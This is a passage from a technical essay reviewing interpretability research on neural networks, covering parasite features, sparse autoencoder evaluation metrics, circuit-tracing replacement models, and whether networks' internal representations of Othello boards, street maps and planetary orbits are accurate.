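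Even simple alignment maps can appear to reveal a mechanism that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe maps that combine two directions unrelated in the network's own computation. One direction separates the inputs into two groups, and moving the activations along the other changes the output. Swapping activations between inputs along a combination of the two can use the difference between the inputs to change the output, even if the network itself never uses that difference this way. They call the result a parasite feature.

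Their thought experiment starts with a network that writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. Someone adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the network behaves as before. Suppose this neuron's value is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", while the value along a direction for grammatical number is −1 for both. Suppose also that the network writes "are" whenever the number value is above 0. The activations, written as (gender, number), are then (−3, −1) for "the man" and (3, −1) for "the woman".

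A researcher now picks the diagonal direction, halfway between the two, and copies the woman's value along it into the sentence about the man. The activations differ by (6, 0), and the part of this difference that lies along the diagonal is (3, 3). The man's activations therefore become

(−3, −1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2)

The number reading is now 2, so the network outputs "are". The neuron that records gender affects nothing, even though the subject's gender appears to control the verb.

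Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart and tightly enough clustered, compared with how far the activations must move to change the output. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough. In experiments, they used rotations followed by a linear map on just two dimensions. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia network, these maps made the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

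Nobody would believe that claim, since the network doesn't normally write "the woman are". A second case is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. When Llama 3.1, a language network with 8 billion parameters, adds two-digit numbers, it might store whether to carry a 1 because the last digits add up to more than 9. If so, switching this value off in 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps found one that had the predicted effect.

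The researchers then removed the two dimensions that the map had used. The network's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12 per cent on average, give or take 0.13. The drop is a little larger than the variation among the random removals, so the two dimensions may have some role, and other parts of the network may have compensated. But if the network depended on them to carry digits, its accuracy should have fallen much further.

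Sutter, Yao and colleagues also suggest plotting the network's output at every point of the two-dimensional space. In a real case of subject-verb agreement, the inputs already lay in the region that produces their own outputs. In the parasitic cases, the boundary between the groups of inputs was perpendicular to the boundary between the outputs.

The definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent in the network, but the paper doesn't formally define causal independence, which is a weakness. For gender and verbs, English grammar is enough to decide whether the directions are independent, but for the carried 1 the researchers needed further evidence from inside the network. Calling a finding parasitic is therefore another claim about the network's mechanism and needs its own tests.

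*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* rightly calls identifiability a precondition for realist claims, but parasite features also show that it isn't sufficient. Even if exactly one alignment map fits an algorithm to a network, that map may be parasitic.

### Richer questions and simpler explanations

A realist's best reply is to keep running new tests, because a real mechanism has consequences that not every rival explanation predicts. In the network with two copies of X, setting one copy at a time eliminated every explanation but one. In the invented XOR network, setting a neuron in the second pair to 1 when both inputs are 0 makes the network answer 1, which contradicts the explanation that only the first pair matters. Removing the two dimensions in Llama was also a new test, and it undermined a claim that swaps had supported.

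In these small examples, the researcher knows where the rival pathways are. In a large network, a pathway may be active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it. Swaps can also fail to single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms with perfect IIA in a network of only a few neurons. IIA is also computed for one hypothesis at a time, so a high score for one isn't evidence against another that nobody has tested.

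When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed simplicity and similar virtues as standards for interpretability. In the network with two copies, this preference favours the wrong explanations. "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" both fit the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs and are simpler than "A and B both produce the output", but only the longer explanation correctly predicts the results of the interventions. Simplicity also gives no reason to prefer A or B, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the XOR experiments had the same problem at a larger scale, because many incompatible circuits remained after selecting the smallest ones that reproduced the network's behaviour.

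Simplicity is more helpful when the allowed explanations are flexible enough to fit anything, such as maps with the answers built in. The paper likewise recommends restricting the explanations when they are too flexible, and asking more questions when the network has several pathways that are each sufficient.

### Reporting a family of explanations

If a tie remains, researchers can report all the explanations that fit. For the network with two copies of X, a researcher who has tested only ordinary inputs should say that either copy is enough to produce the output. A pragmatist has as much reason to care about this as a realist, because the two simpler explanations agree about every ordinary input but imply different deletions to stop the behaviour. An engineer who has read that A produces the output might delete A, and the behaviour would continue.

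*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to work with such families without listing their members. It counts two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can then ask whether two networks share an interpretation before they know what it is.

The test is called Congruity. Researchers make a variant of one network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation the same. They then check whether the variant's activations are more similar to those of its original or to those of the other network, where similarity means that a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, each should win about half the time. Each round makes one such comparison for each network. If s is the number of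 times the original wins in n rounds, the score is

Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

One hundred rounds give 200 comparisons. The score is 1 if the original wins 100 of them and 0.1 if it wins 190.

The researchers first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same procedure had high scores. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. A few pairs from different families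 scored higher than expected, and the paper gives no firm explanation for this.

Congruity still has some of the earlier problems. To make the variants, researchers have to know which components lie outside the circuit, and the XOR experiments show that a network can have many circuits that work equally well. Its similarity measure is linear, so it may also miss a resemblance between networks that store the same information in different ways.

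The score of 0.43 also doesn't settle how large a family should be. Two of the procedures could differ only in whether they sort the numbers upwards or downwards. They would give the same answer for every list, so a pragmatist who only wants to predict answers can treat them as one explanation. A realist would have to treat them as separate explanations, because the list would be in a different order halfway through the computation.

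## Do fidelity scores show which features are shared?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often produce tens of thousands of network features, too many to check by hand, so researchers judge an SAE by a few summary scores. Weisberg's weighted feature matching also produces a single number, but only after someone has listed the features and checked each one. The usual SAE scores don't require such a list, because they measure how well the SAE reproduces the network's activations or outputs. Researchers infer from a high score that the SAE has found the right network features.

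### Two scores for a reconstruction

Explained variance measures how close an SAE's reconstruction ĥ comes to the original activations h:

explained variance = 1 − 𝔼‖h − ĥ‖² / 𝔼‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation, and 𝔼 is an average over inputs. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that does no better than always predicting h̄ scores 0.

The second score, loss recovered, concerns the network's output. Researchers put ĥ in place of h, let the network finish its run and record its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. They compare this with the loss for the original activations and the loss when they replace the activations with zeros:

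loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

If the loss is 3 with the original activations, 10 with zeros in their place and 3.7 with the reconstruction, the score is (10 − 3.7)/(10 − 3) = 6.3/7, or 90 per cent. Zeros usually ruin the output, so a reconstruction can do noticeable damage and still score well.

Both scores can be perfect when the SAE has found the wrong units. Suppose someone trains an SAE on the station network and it learns six entries, one for each possible trip. Only one entry is active at a time, and its direction is the network's activations on that trip. The reconstruction is exact, so both scores are 1. But no entry corresponds to the direction that stores the order of the stations, and a researcher who named the entries would conclude that the network looks up every trip in a table. Training wouldn't correct this, because it rewards sparse lists, and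 a list with one active entry is as sparse as possible.

### Variance and importance

Explained variance also weights a network's features in a way that may have little to do with their importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two properties of its input, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs, yet in its last layer before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for only about 5 per cent. An explanation that omitted the hard property would lose about five percentage points of explained variance but miss one of the network's two tasks.

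Other standard analyses have the same bias. Principal component analysis finds the directions with the most variance, and in this network the first few components separated inputs by the easy property and barely reflected the hard one. Representational similarity analysis compares two networks by which inputs each represents similarly. By this measure, a network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task.

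Lampinen and colleagues give two main reasons why easy properties take up more of the variance in a network's representations than hard ones. Networks tend to learn easy properties first, and whatever they learn first takes up more of the variance. Training a network on the hard property first narrowed the gap. The second reason is that a network can compute a nonlinear property in several ways, which can spread the property's variance over more dimensions and make two networks that compute it look different. The detailed results come from small networks on artificial tasks, but Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and in larger networks trained on more natural data.

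Loss recovered detects this kind of omission better, because a network that loses the hard property gets worse at its task. But the score is an average, so a network feature that matters only on rare inputs hardly affects it. Interventions can also miss the hard property, because researchers usually intervene on directions they found with a variance-based method. They may confirm that the easy property matters without looking for the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the network's behaviour as completely as possible, since behaviour that no known direction explains is a sign that something is missing.

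### Recovering directions that researchers planted

To test directly whether an SAE that reconstructs activations well has found the right units, researchers need activations whose units they already know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, which served as the network's features. Each activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of these directions. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones, to match the way the data was generated.

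They measured recovery by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each true direction, they found the most similar direction in the SAE. The table shows how many true directions had a close match, which meant a similarity above 0.8 in the count they give for BatchTopK. Every direction was equally common in the simpler setting, but in the harder one some were thousands of times more common than others, which is closer to what researchers see in real networks.

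| SAE design | How it keeps the list sparse | Recovered, simpler setting | Recovered, harder setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | keeps a fixed number of entries for every input | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | keeps a fixed number on average over a batch of inputs | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | learns a threshold for each entry | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | has nested groups of entries that must each rebuild the activations | almost none | 7–9% |

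In the simpler setting, the three designs that failed still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. TopK succeeded, so the task was solvable. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features per input allows fewer other solutions.

In the harder setting, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, although TopK recovered around five times as many directions as the others. Almost all the recovered directions were common ones. The score was high partly because the most common 8 per cent of directions in this set-up account for about 55 per cent of all occurrences. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance without finding most of the directions, just as an explanation of Lampinen's network could leave out the hard property.

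### Random baselines on real networks

Nobody has a list of the true directions in a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could learn less. They mainly used activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. One version had a frozen decoder, so its directions stayed random. Another had a frozen encoder, so random patterns determined what activated each entry. A third had a "soft-frozen" decoder, which could adjust its directions as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

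Besides explained variance, they used three common tests:

- Automated interpretability: one language network describes an entry from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it.
- Sparse probing: a probe has to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from one entry or a handful of them.
- Causal editing: researchers copy entries from "Tokyo" into "Paris" to make the network place Paris in Japan, and check that it still says Parisians speak French.

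Korznikov and colleagues give these headline scores:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is less damaging to SAEs than it looks from the table, because the soft-frozen baseline, which came closest overall, is the least random. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting positions, which lets them turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts perpendicular to a network feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. The stricter baselines did clearly worse on two tests. They explained about 60 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for the ordinary SAE, and mostly scored around 0.6 on causal editing.

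Still, a similarity of 0.6 would not have counted as recovery in the artificial test, and the soft-frozen SAE got nearly full marks. On sparse probing, even random directions could match an ordinary SAE, because with more than 73,000 entries to choose from, some will correlate with a concept by chance. These tests can therefore give high scores to an SAE whose directions are only loosely related to the network's own.

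In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network instead of the SAE. They trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia language networks and on copies with random parameters. The two sets of SAEs got similar automated interpretability scores in many settings, especially for larger networks. As a control, they gave the trained network random noise in place of each token, and the score fell to about chance.

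Loss recovered isn't informative for this comparison. A random network predicts text very badly whether it runs on the original activations or on the reconstruction, so there is no good performance for the reconstruction to recover.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in what the entries responded to. For each entry, they measured how widely its activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

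H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the entry's activity that falls on token i. An entry that responds only to "bank" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four tokens has 2 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if entries there respond to more abstract things. In the random networks it stayed low.

The descriptions of the random networks' entries may be true, since an entry can really respond to a single word. But, as with the probes on random versions of BERT, a high score doesn't show that the network learned anything. The type of data may also matter. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

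### Which scores track recovery?

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic artificial test, with 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. Some directions tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, so that "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their SAEs only 4,096 entries because SAEs for real networks probably also have fewer entries than the network has features.

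Two scores measure recovery. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs the SAE's directions one to one with true directions and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. The F1 score measures how well each entry's activity matches the right inputs, with penalties for false alarms and misses. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores, even though they explained relatively little variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose their active entries one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They explained relatively more variance but did poorly on both scores. They improved their reconstructions by exploiting accidental overlaps between directions, without learning the directions themselves.

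Chanin (2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*) used this artificial data to test scores from SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests. He trained 35 SAEs and checked whether each score ranked them in the same order as MCC did. Two of the scores involve deleting entries. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the entries most important to a probe for one class, such as one profession, and measures how much more that probe's accuracy falls than the accuracy of probes for related classes. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It deletes the entries linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

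The table shows rank correlations with MCC, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. All the tasks involve directions the SAEs were large enough to learn.

| Score | Few entries | Many entries |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for a single direction (1 or 16 entries) | +0.70 | +0.49 |
| TPP (10 or 500 entries deleted) | −0.03 | +0.60 |
| SCR (10 or 500 entries deleted) | +0.65 | −0.64 |

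Sparse probing was the most dependable score. TPP was unrelated to recovery at its usual setting of 10 entries. It did better with 500, but it then correlated with recovery even more strongly when the task concerned directions that the SAEs weren't expected to track, so it was probably measuring something else. SCR's ranking of the SAEs reversed as the number of entries grew. Even at 10, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On a real network, some SAEs' TPP and SCR scores fell as training continued, which would imply that training made them worse.

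The result for sparse probing is compatible with the success of random directions on the same kind of test, because a score can rank SAEs in roughly the right order even if a high value doesn't show that any of them found the right directions. In Chanin's experiment, nearly every trained SAE detected single directions with over 99 per cent accuracy from 16 entries, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin also measured the noise in single-entry probing by repeating it on one real SAE, and found that two single runs had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between ordinary and random SAEs in the headline comparison was 0.03, so the test may be too coarse to separate them.

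Chanin could not check automated interpretability or causal editing this way. The first needs real text, and the second needs a network that produces answers. An SAE that recovers every planted direction has described the artificial activations correctly, but no later layers use such activations, so tests on them can't show whether a network would use those directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend artificial data as a minimum test. SAEs are built on the assumption that activations are sums of directions. The artificial data satisfy this assumption exactly, so a design that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real network. This is a good argument as long as the artificial task is otherwise no harder than the real one, which nobody can check without knowing the real network's features. Passing the test also doesn't show that a design will work on a real network, because the network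 may store some information in another form, such as a circle.

The results also depend on the details of the artificial data. At SCR's usual setting, its correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variants of the data. Some results do carry over to real networks, where Matryoshka SAEs also combine poor reconstruction with good scores. This suggests that the artificial data reproduce at least part of what makes real activations difficult.

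### A guarantee about loss

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a mathematical guarantee instead of another benchmark. They replace the activations in one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and ask whether the resulting predictions are good enough to put a useful upper limit on the original network's expected loss. Without the allowance for sampling error, the limit is

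R(M) ≤ R(S) + ε + Δη

R(M) is the original network's expected loss. R(S) is the loss with a reconstruction that uses only entries that were active on a separate set of calibration texts. The gap ε is the average difference in loss that the full reconstruction makes. The last term covers new texts that activate other entries, where η is how often this happens and Δ is the largest difference in loss it could cause.

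The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, if the network and the SAE stay fixed, the test texts are independent random samples from the same source as the texts the guarantee covers, and the calibration texts are separate from the test texts. The loss must also have an upper bound. To ensure this, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix the network's predictions with a uniform guess over all tokens, in equal parts in their main experiments.

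The limit counts as informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly, which is 16.97 bits for the language model Llama-3-8B. With an SAE at layer 30, the measured terms add up to 6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 = 7.17 bits, which is well below that loss. At layer 16, they already add up to 17.05 bits, so no amount of test data could make the limit informative. The same is true of the three earlier layers tested.

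Passing this test is a modest achievement. Layer 20 passes with enough data, even though its reconstruction raises the loss from about 5.3 to 8.7 bits and preserves the network's most likely next token only 36 per cent of the time. Researchers can also get a tighter limit on the network's loss by testing the network directly, without an SAE. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal accept this because they want to know how much predictive information the reconstruction keeps, and they explicitly exclude the meaning and causal role of individual entries. Two SAEs with the same values for the terms in the formula get the same guarantee, even if only one has found the network's own units.

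### Replacement models

A reconstruction of one layer doesn't show how the layers work together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, therefore uses a "replacement model", a version of the network that computes with more interpretable units. This model keeps the attention components, which move information between tokens, but a cross-layer transcoder replaces the components that process each token separately.

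The largest replacement model for an 18-layer transformer chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by testing only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make a "local replacement model". They fix the attention patterns at their original values and add back the transcoder's error at each step. Its outputs then match the original model's exactly, but only because of these corrections. To show how much the interpretable units contribute, they draw a graph that traces the output back to the tokens in the prompt, with separate nodes for the units and the errors.

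Two scores summarise the graph. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt, rather than at an error node, and travels through interpretable units. The completeness score is the average share of each node's inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that affect the output more.

In a hypothetical graph, the output gets 80 per cent of its input from one unit and 20 per cent from an error node. The unit gets 75 per cent of its input from the prompt and 25 per cent from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The completeness score weights the output by 1 and the unit by 0.8, which gives (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75)/1.8, or about 0.78. Completeness is higher because it includes credit for steps that are only partly explained.

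Neither score measures whether the units are the right ones. A transcoder with one unit for each trip on the railway would leave no errors and so score 1 on both. Ameisen and colleagues tested the mechanism separately by changing a unit's activity in the original network and checking whether other units and the output responded as the graph predicted. The results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

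The graphs also don't show why attention moves information from one token to another. In one example, the network completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, but almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" affects the answer by directing attention. Because the method fixes the attention patterns in advance, that influence doesn't appear in the graph as an error and lowers neither score.

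## How accurately does a network represent the world?

Even a perfect explanation of a network does not establish how accurately the network represents the world. A researcher can call the station network's even spacing an error only after showing that the readings represent the railway at all, and that the distances between the readings are part of that representation.

### Structure that a network exploits

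Some philosophers hold that an internal structure can represent something partly because the relations among its parts match relations in the world. For example, rats have brain cells that respond to particular places, and the cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. Rats may use this pattern to plan routes. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies the idea to networks that process text. Because such matches are very easy to find, as Newman's objection showed, Williams thinks a match can support representation only if the system uses it in a way that explains the system's success at a task.

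Exploitation has two parts. One is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing responds to the internal relations. Slight differences in colour between the neurons in a person's brain might happen to match some order in the person's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to those colours. The other is success relevance, which means that the system does better because its internal structure matches this particular structure in the world. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its activity patterns, the asteroids don't help explain how the frog survives.

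The stored order of the stations passes both tests on eastbound trips. If a researcher swaps the readings of B and C throughout the network, all three eastbound answers become wrong. Correcting the spacing doesn't change any answers, so Williams's account supports the defence that distances aren't part of what the readings represent. The spacing would count as the network's error only if the network used it, for instance to predict travel times.

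### Text and the world behind it

Success relevance is hard to establish for a network that has only processed text. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable and learns to imitate the messages of two stranded people. It can produce a sensible reply about coconuts without any way of connecting the word to a coconut. Williams thinks structural correspondence might answer this challenge, but only if researchers can rule out a rival explanation. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and others found that the activations for colour words in several language networks were arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. But the way people use colour words has a similar structure, so the networks may exploit only the match with word use, in which case the match with colours would be a side effect.

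The answer also depends on the network's task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A network that answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but still succeed at predicting what people write. Williams chooses between these descriptions of the task by looking at what training rewarded. Training to predict the next token rewards probable text, whether or not it is true. Later training on human ratings can reward an answer because it is true, which gives the network a task that involves the world.

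Williams proposes an experiment to separate the two explanations. Researchers would adjust the activations to match either the real facts or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves performance more. This works only where the two differ, as they probably do for Australia, which people often mention together with Sydney. A 2023 study by Yida Chen and others came close to running this experiment. They found directions for latitude and longitude in two language networks and pushed the activations for a city away from its real location. The networks became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations towards the real location helped only slightly.

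Williams thinks the researchers in this study should have scored the networks on whether their answers were probable, not on whether they were true, because the networks had been trained only to predict text. This matters little for a question such as which country Tokyo is in, because the probable answer is also the true one. His more serious reservation is that nobody ran the same test on word statistics, so the result shows that the networks use something that corresponds to geography, but not that this correspondence explains their success.

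### Room for error

Geiger and colleagues set three conditions for representation: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. These match three criteria that Harding, one of the co-authors, proposed in 2023. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) discusses these criteria.

The possibility of misrepresentation matters most, because without it accuracy has no meaning. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain this with another frog example. Suppose flies usually cause a certain state in the frog's brain, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. To say the frog mistakes a bee for a fly, we need a reason to think the state is supposed to indicate flies. Many philosophers find this reason in the state's selection history, which for a network is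 its training.

Once researchers have such a standard, they can test for misrepresentation. Suppose a network wrongly writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers check whether a probe reads "plural" from the activations. If it does, they change the activations until the probe reads "singular" and run the network again with that change. If the verb is now singular, the network probably made the mistake because it had misrepresented the subject as plural. If the probe had read "singular" from the start, the mistake more likely happened in a later step.

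Yetman rejects the misrepresentation criterion. It is meant to let accurate representations explain success and inaccurate ones explain failure, but he argues that neither does so alone. A driver with a perfect map of Toronto will get lost if he holds it the wrong way round. A mostly inaccurate representation can also support reliable success, as when a driver uses only the highways and his map is wrong about everything except them.

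The highway map is a good objection to inferring accuracy from success, but it doesn't count against Harding's criterion, which requires only that misrepresentation be possible. A map with the wrong streets clearly misrepresents them. The frog also provides a separate reason for the criterion that doesn't depend on success. The map example does show that a network's good performance is evidence of accuracy only for the features the task needs. Testing its accuracy on other features requires tasks that depend on them.

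Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto should help explain a driver's success on many routes, not just one. Performance on new tasks is therefore important evidence, and recent studies have begun to collect it.

### The Othello board

The best-known early evidence came from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white tiles on a 64-square board and flip each other's tiles. In 2022 Kenneth Li and others trained a transformer on 20 million sequences of legal moves, without telling it about the board. According to Yetman, at its best it chose a legal move 99.99 per cent of the time. When the researchers withheld a quarter of the game's possible continuations from training, it still scored 99.98 per cent, so it can't simply have memorised games.

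The researchers then trained a probe for each square to read that square's contents from the activations. Linear probes did badly, while more flexible ones reached about 98 per cent accuracy. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, a critical review of this work, points out that a flexible probe might have computed the board from a record of the moves. Neel Nanda and others later removed most of this doubt by training linear probes to read "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of "black", "white" or "empty". These probes reached 99.5 per cent. The network's activations represented each tile relative to the player whose turn it was. When the researchers changed the activations for a square, the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

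If the average accuracy for a single square is 99.5 per cent and errors are independent, all 64 squares will be right only about 73 per cent of the time. The network can still make legal moves, because a wrong square often has no effect on which moves are legal.

In 2024 a group of student researchers studied how the network works out the board and found many narrow rules, some of which contradict each other. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". The students concluded that the network combines many such rules instead of following one compact procedure. This finding is about how the network computes the board, so it doesn't make the resulting board less accurate, but it gives researchers a reason to look for errors in unusual positions, where the rules may not cancel out each other's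 mistakes.

### Two routes to the same corner

Another way to test a network's map is to check whether it treats different routes to the same place alike. If two taxis reach the same corner by different streets, the same turns are open to both. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) measured this consistency in transformers trained on routes through a street map. One network, trained on random routes, scored 100 per cent when the test covered only the next turn, but 50 per cent on the full test, which included longer continuations. Many corners allow the same turns, so a network can predict a legal one without tracking the current location.

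The study also tested Othello networks by replacing some of their chosen moves with other legal ones. The network trained on artificial games kept playing almost perfectly, so its representation of the game remained reliable outside familiar play. The one trained on championship games failed immediately, probably because strong players rarely reach the positions that these replacements create.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks use what they have learned about the world when they learn something new. They call their test an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a tendency to learn some patterns rather than others from limited data. If a network has learned how Othello works, it should readily learn new facts that depend on the board.

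In the simplest version, the researchers give every state of the world a random label, 0 or 1. They train the network further on a few labelled examples and look at its predictions for new ones. They repeat this with many sets of labels and calculate two scores:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

R-IB is high if the network gives the same label to inputs that lead to the same state, and D-IB is high if it gives different labels to inputs that lead to different states. A network that labelled everything 1 would score perfectly on R-IB and fail on D-IB, so both scores matter. The scores depend only on whether two states are the same, so they don't change if a network records tiles as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

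One of the worlds was a line with five positions. Each input was a list of moves (left, right or stay). From the first position, "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to the second. The table gives the scores on this line and on Othello for a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads its input one step at a time. Scores range from 0, for an uninformative network, to 1. The untrained networks started the labelling task with random parameters.

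| Network | R-IB, line | D-IB, line | R-IB, Othello | D-IB, Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

All the trained networks always chose legal moves on the line, and did so about 90 per cent of the time or more in Othello. Yet training on Othello games left the transformer's R-IB almost unchanged and lowered its D-IB from 0.84 to 0.62, so it became worse at telling boards apart on a new task.

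Vafa and colleagues found that the likely reason is that the networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one network further to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board, but frequently one with the same legal moves as the true board. The network had recovered the part of the board that its original training rewarded.

This result does not necessarily contradict the almost perfect probe results, because the experiments used different networks and measured different things. The probes showed that the activations contain information about the board, while the inductive bias test measures whether a network relies on such information when it learns a new task. A network could contain an accurate representation of the board and still learn new tasks from something easier. The test scores have practical value because networks with better scores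 also learned more easily to answer new questions about the board, such as which player had more tiles.

### Orbits without gravity

In the same study's main experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts planets' orbits would also learn the law behind them. Johannes Kepler had described the orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also covers many other phenomena. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, it accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variance in positions, so its typical error was below 1 per cent of their spread.

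In Newton's theory, the relative positions, relative velocities and masses of the bodies determine what happens next. The researchers made 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of these quantities, trained the network further on each, and then looked at its other predictions. It often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

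They also trained it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). As a comparison, they trained a system that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and its predictions led to the correct law every time.

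That comparison is somewhat unfair because the network had to infer the masses from positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the data may barely reveal it. But the missing masses can't explain why three of the five formulas left out the distance to the sun, which follows directly from the positions.

A reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), suggests that the result depends heavily on the network's design. It identifies three inductive biases that the original transformer lacked. Two of them, smoothness and stability, concern how the network handles space. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and a transformer starts training with no information about which tokens stand for neighbouring places. The third concerns how much of the past the network can use. The revised network learned something like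 Kepler's geometry when it could use a long history, and something like Newton's forces when it could use only a short one.

This reply weakens any general claim that transformers can't learn physics from orbits, but it doesn't undermine the earlier finding about the original network. It also shows why the choice of feature matters, since a network that had learned Kepler's ellipses would represent the shape of the orbits correctly but fail a test about forces. Vafa and colleagues tested for Newton's quantities, so their results don't show how much of Kepler's geometry their network had learned.

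### Strong storms that look alike

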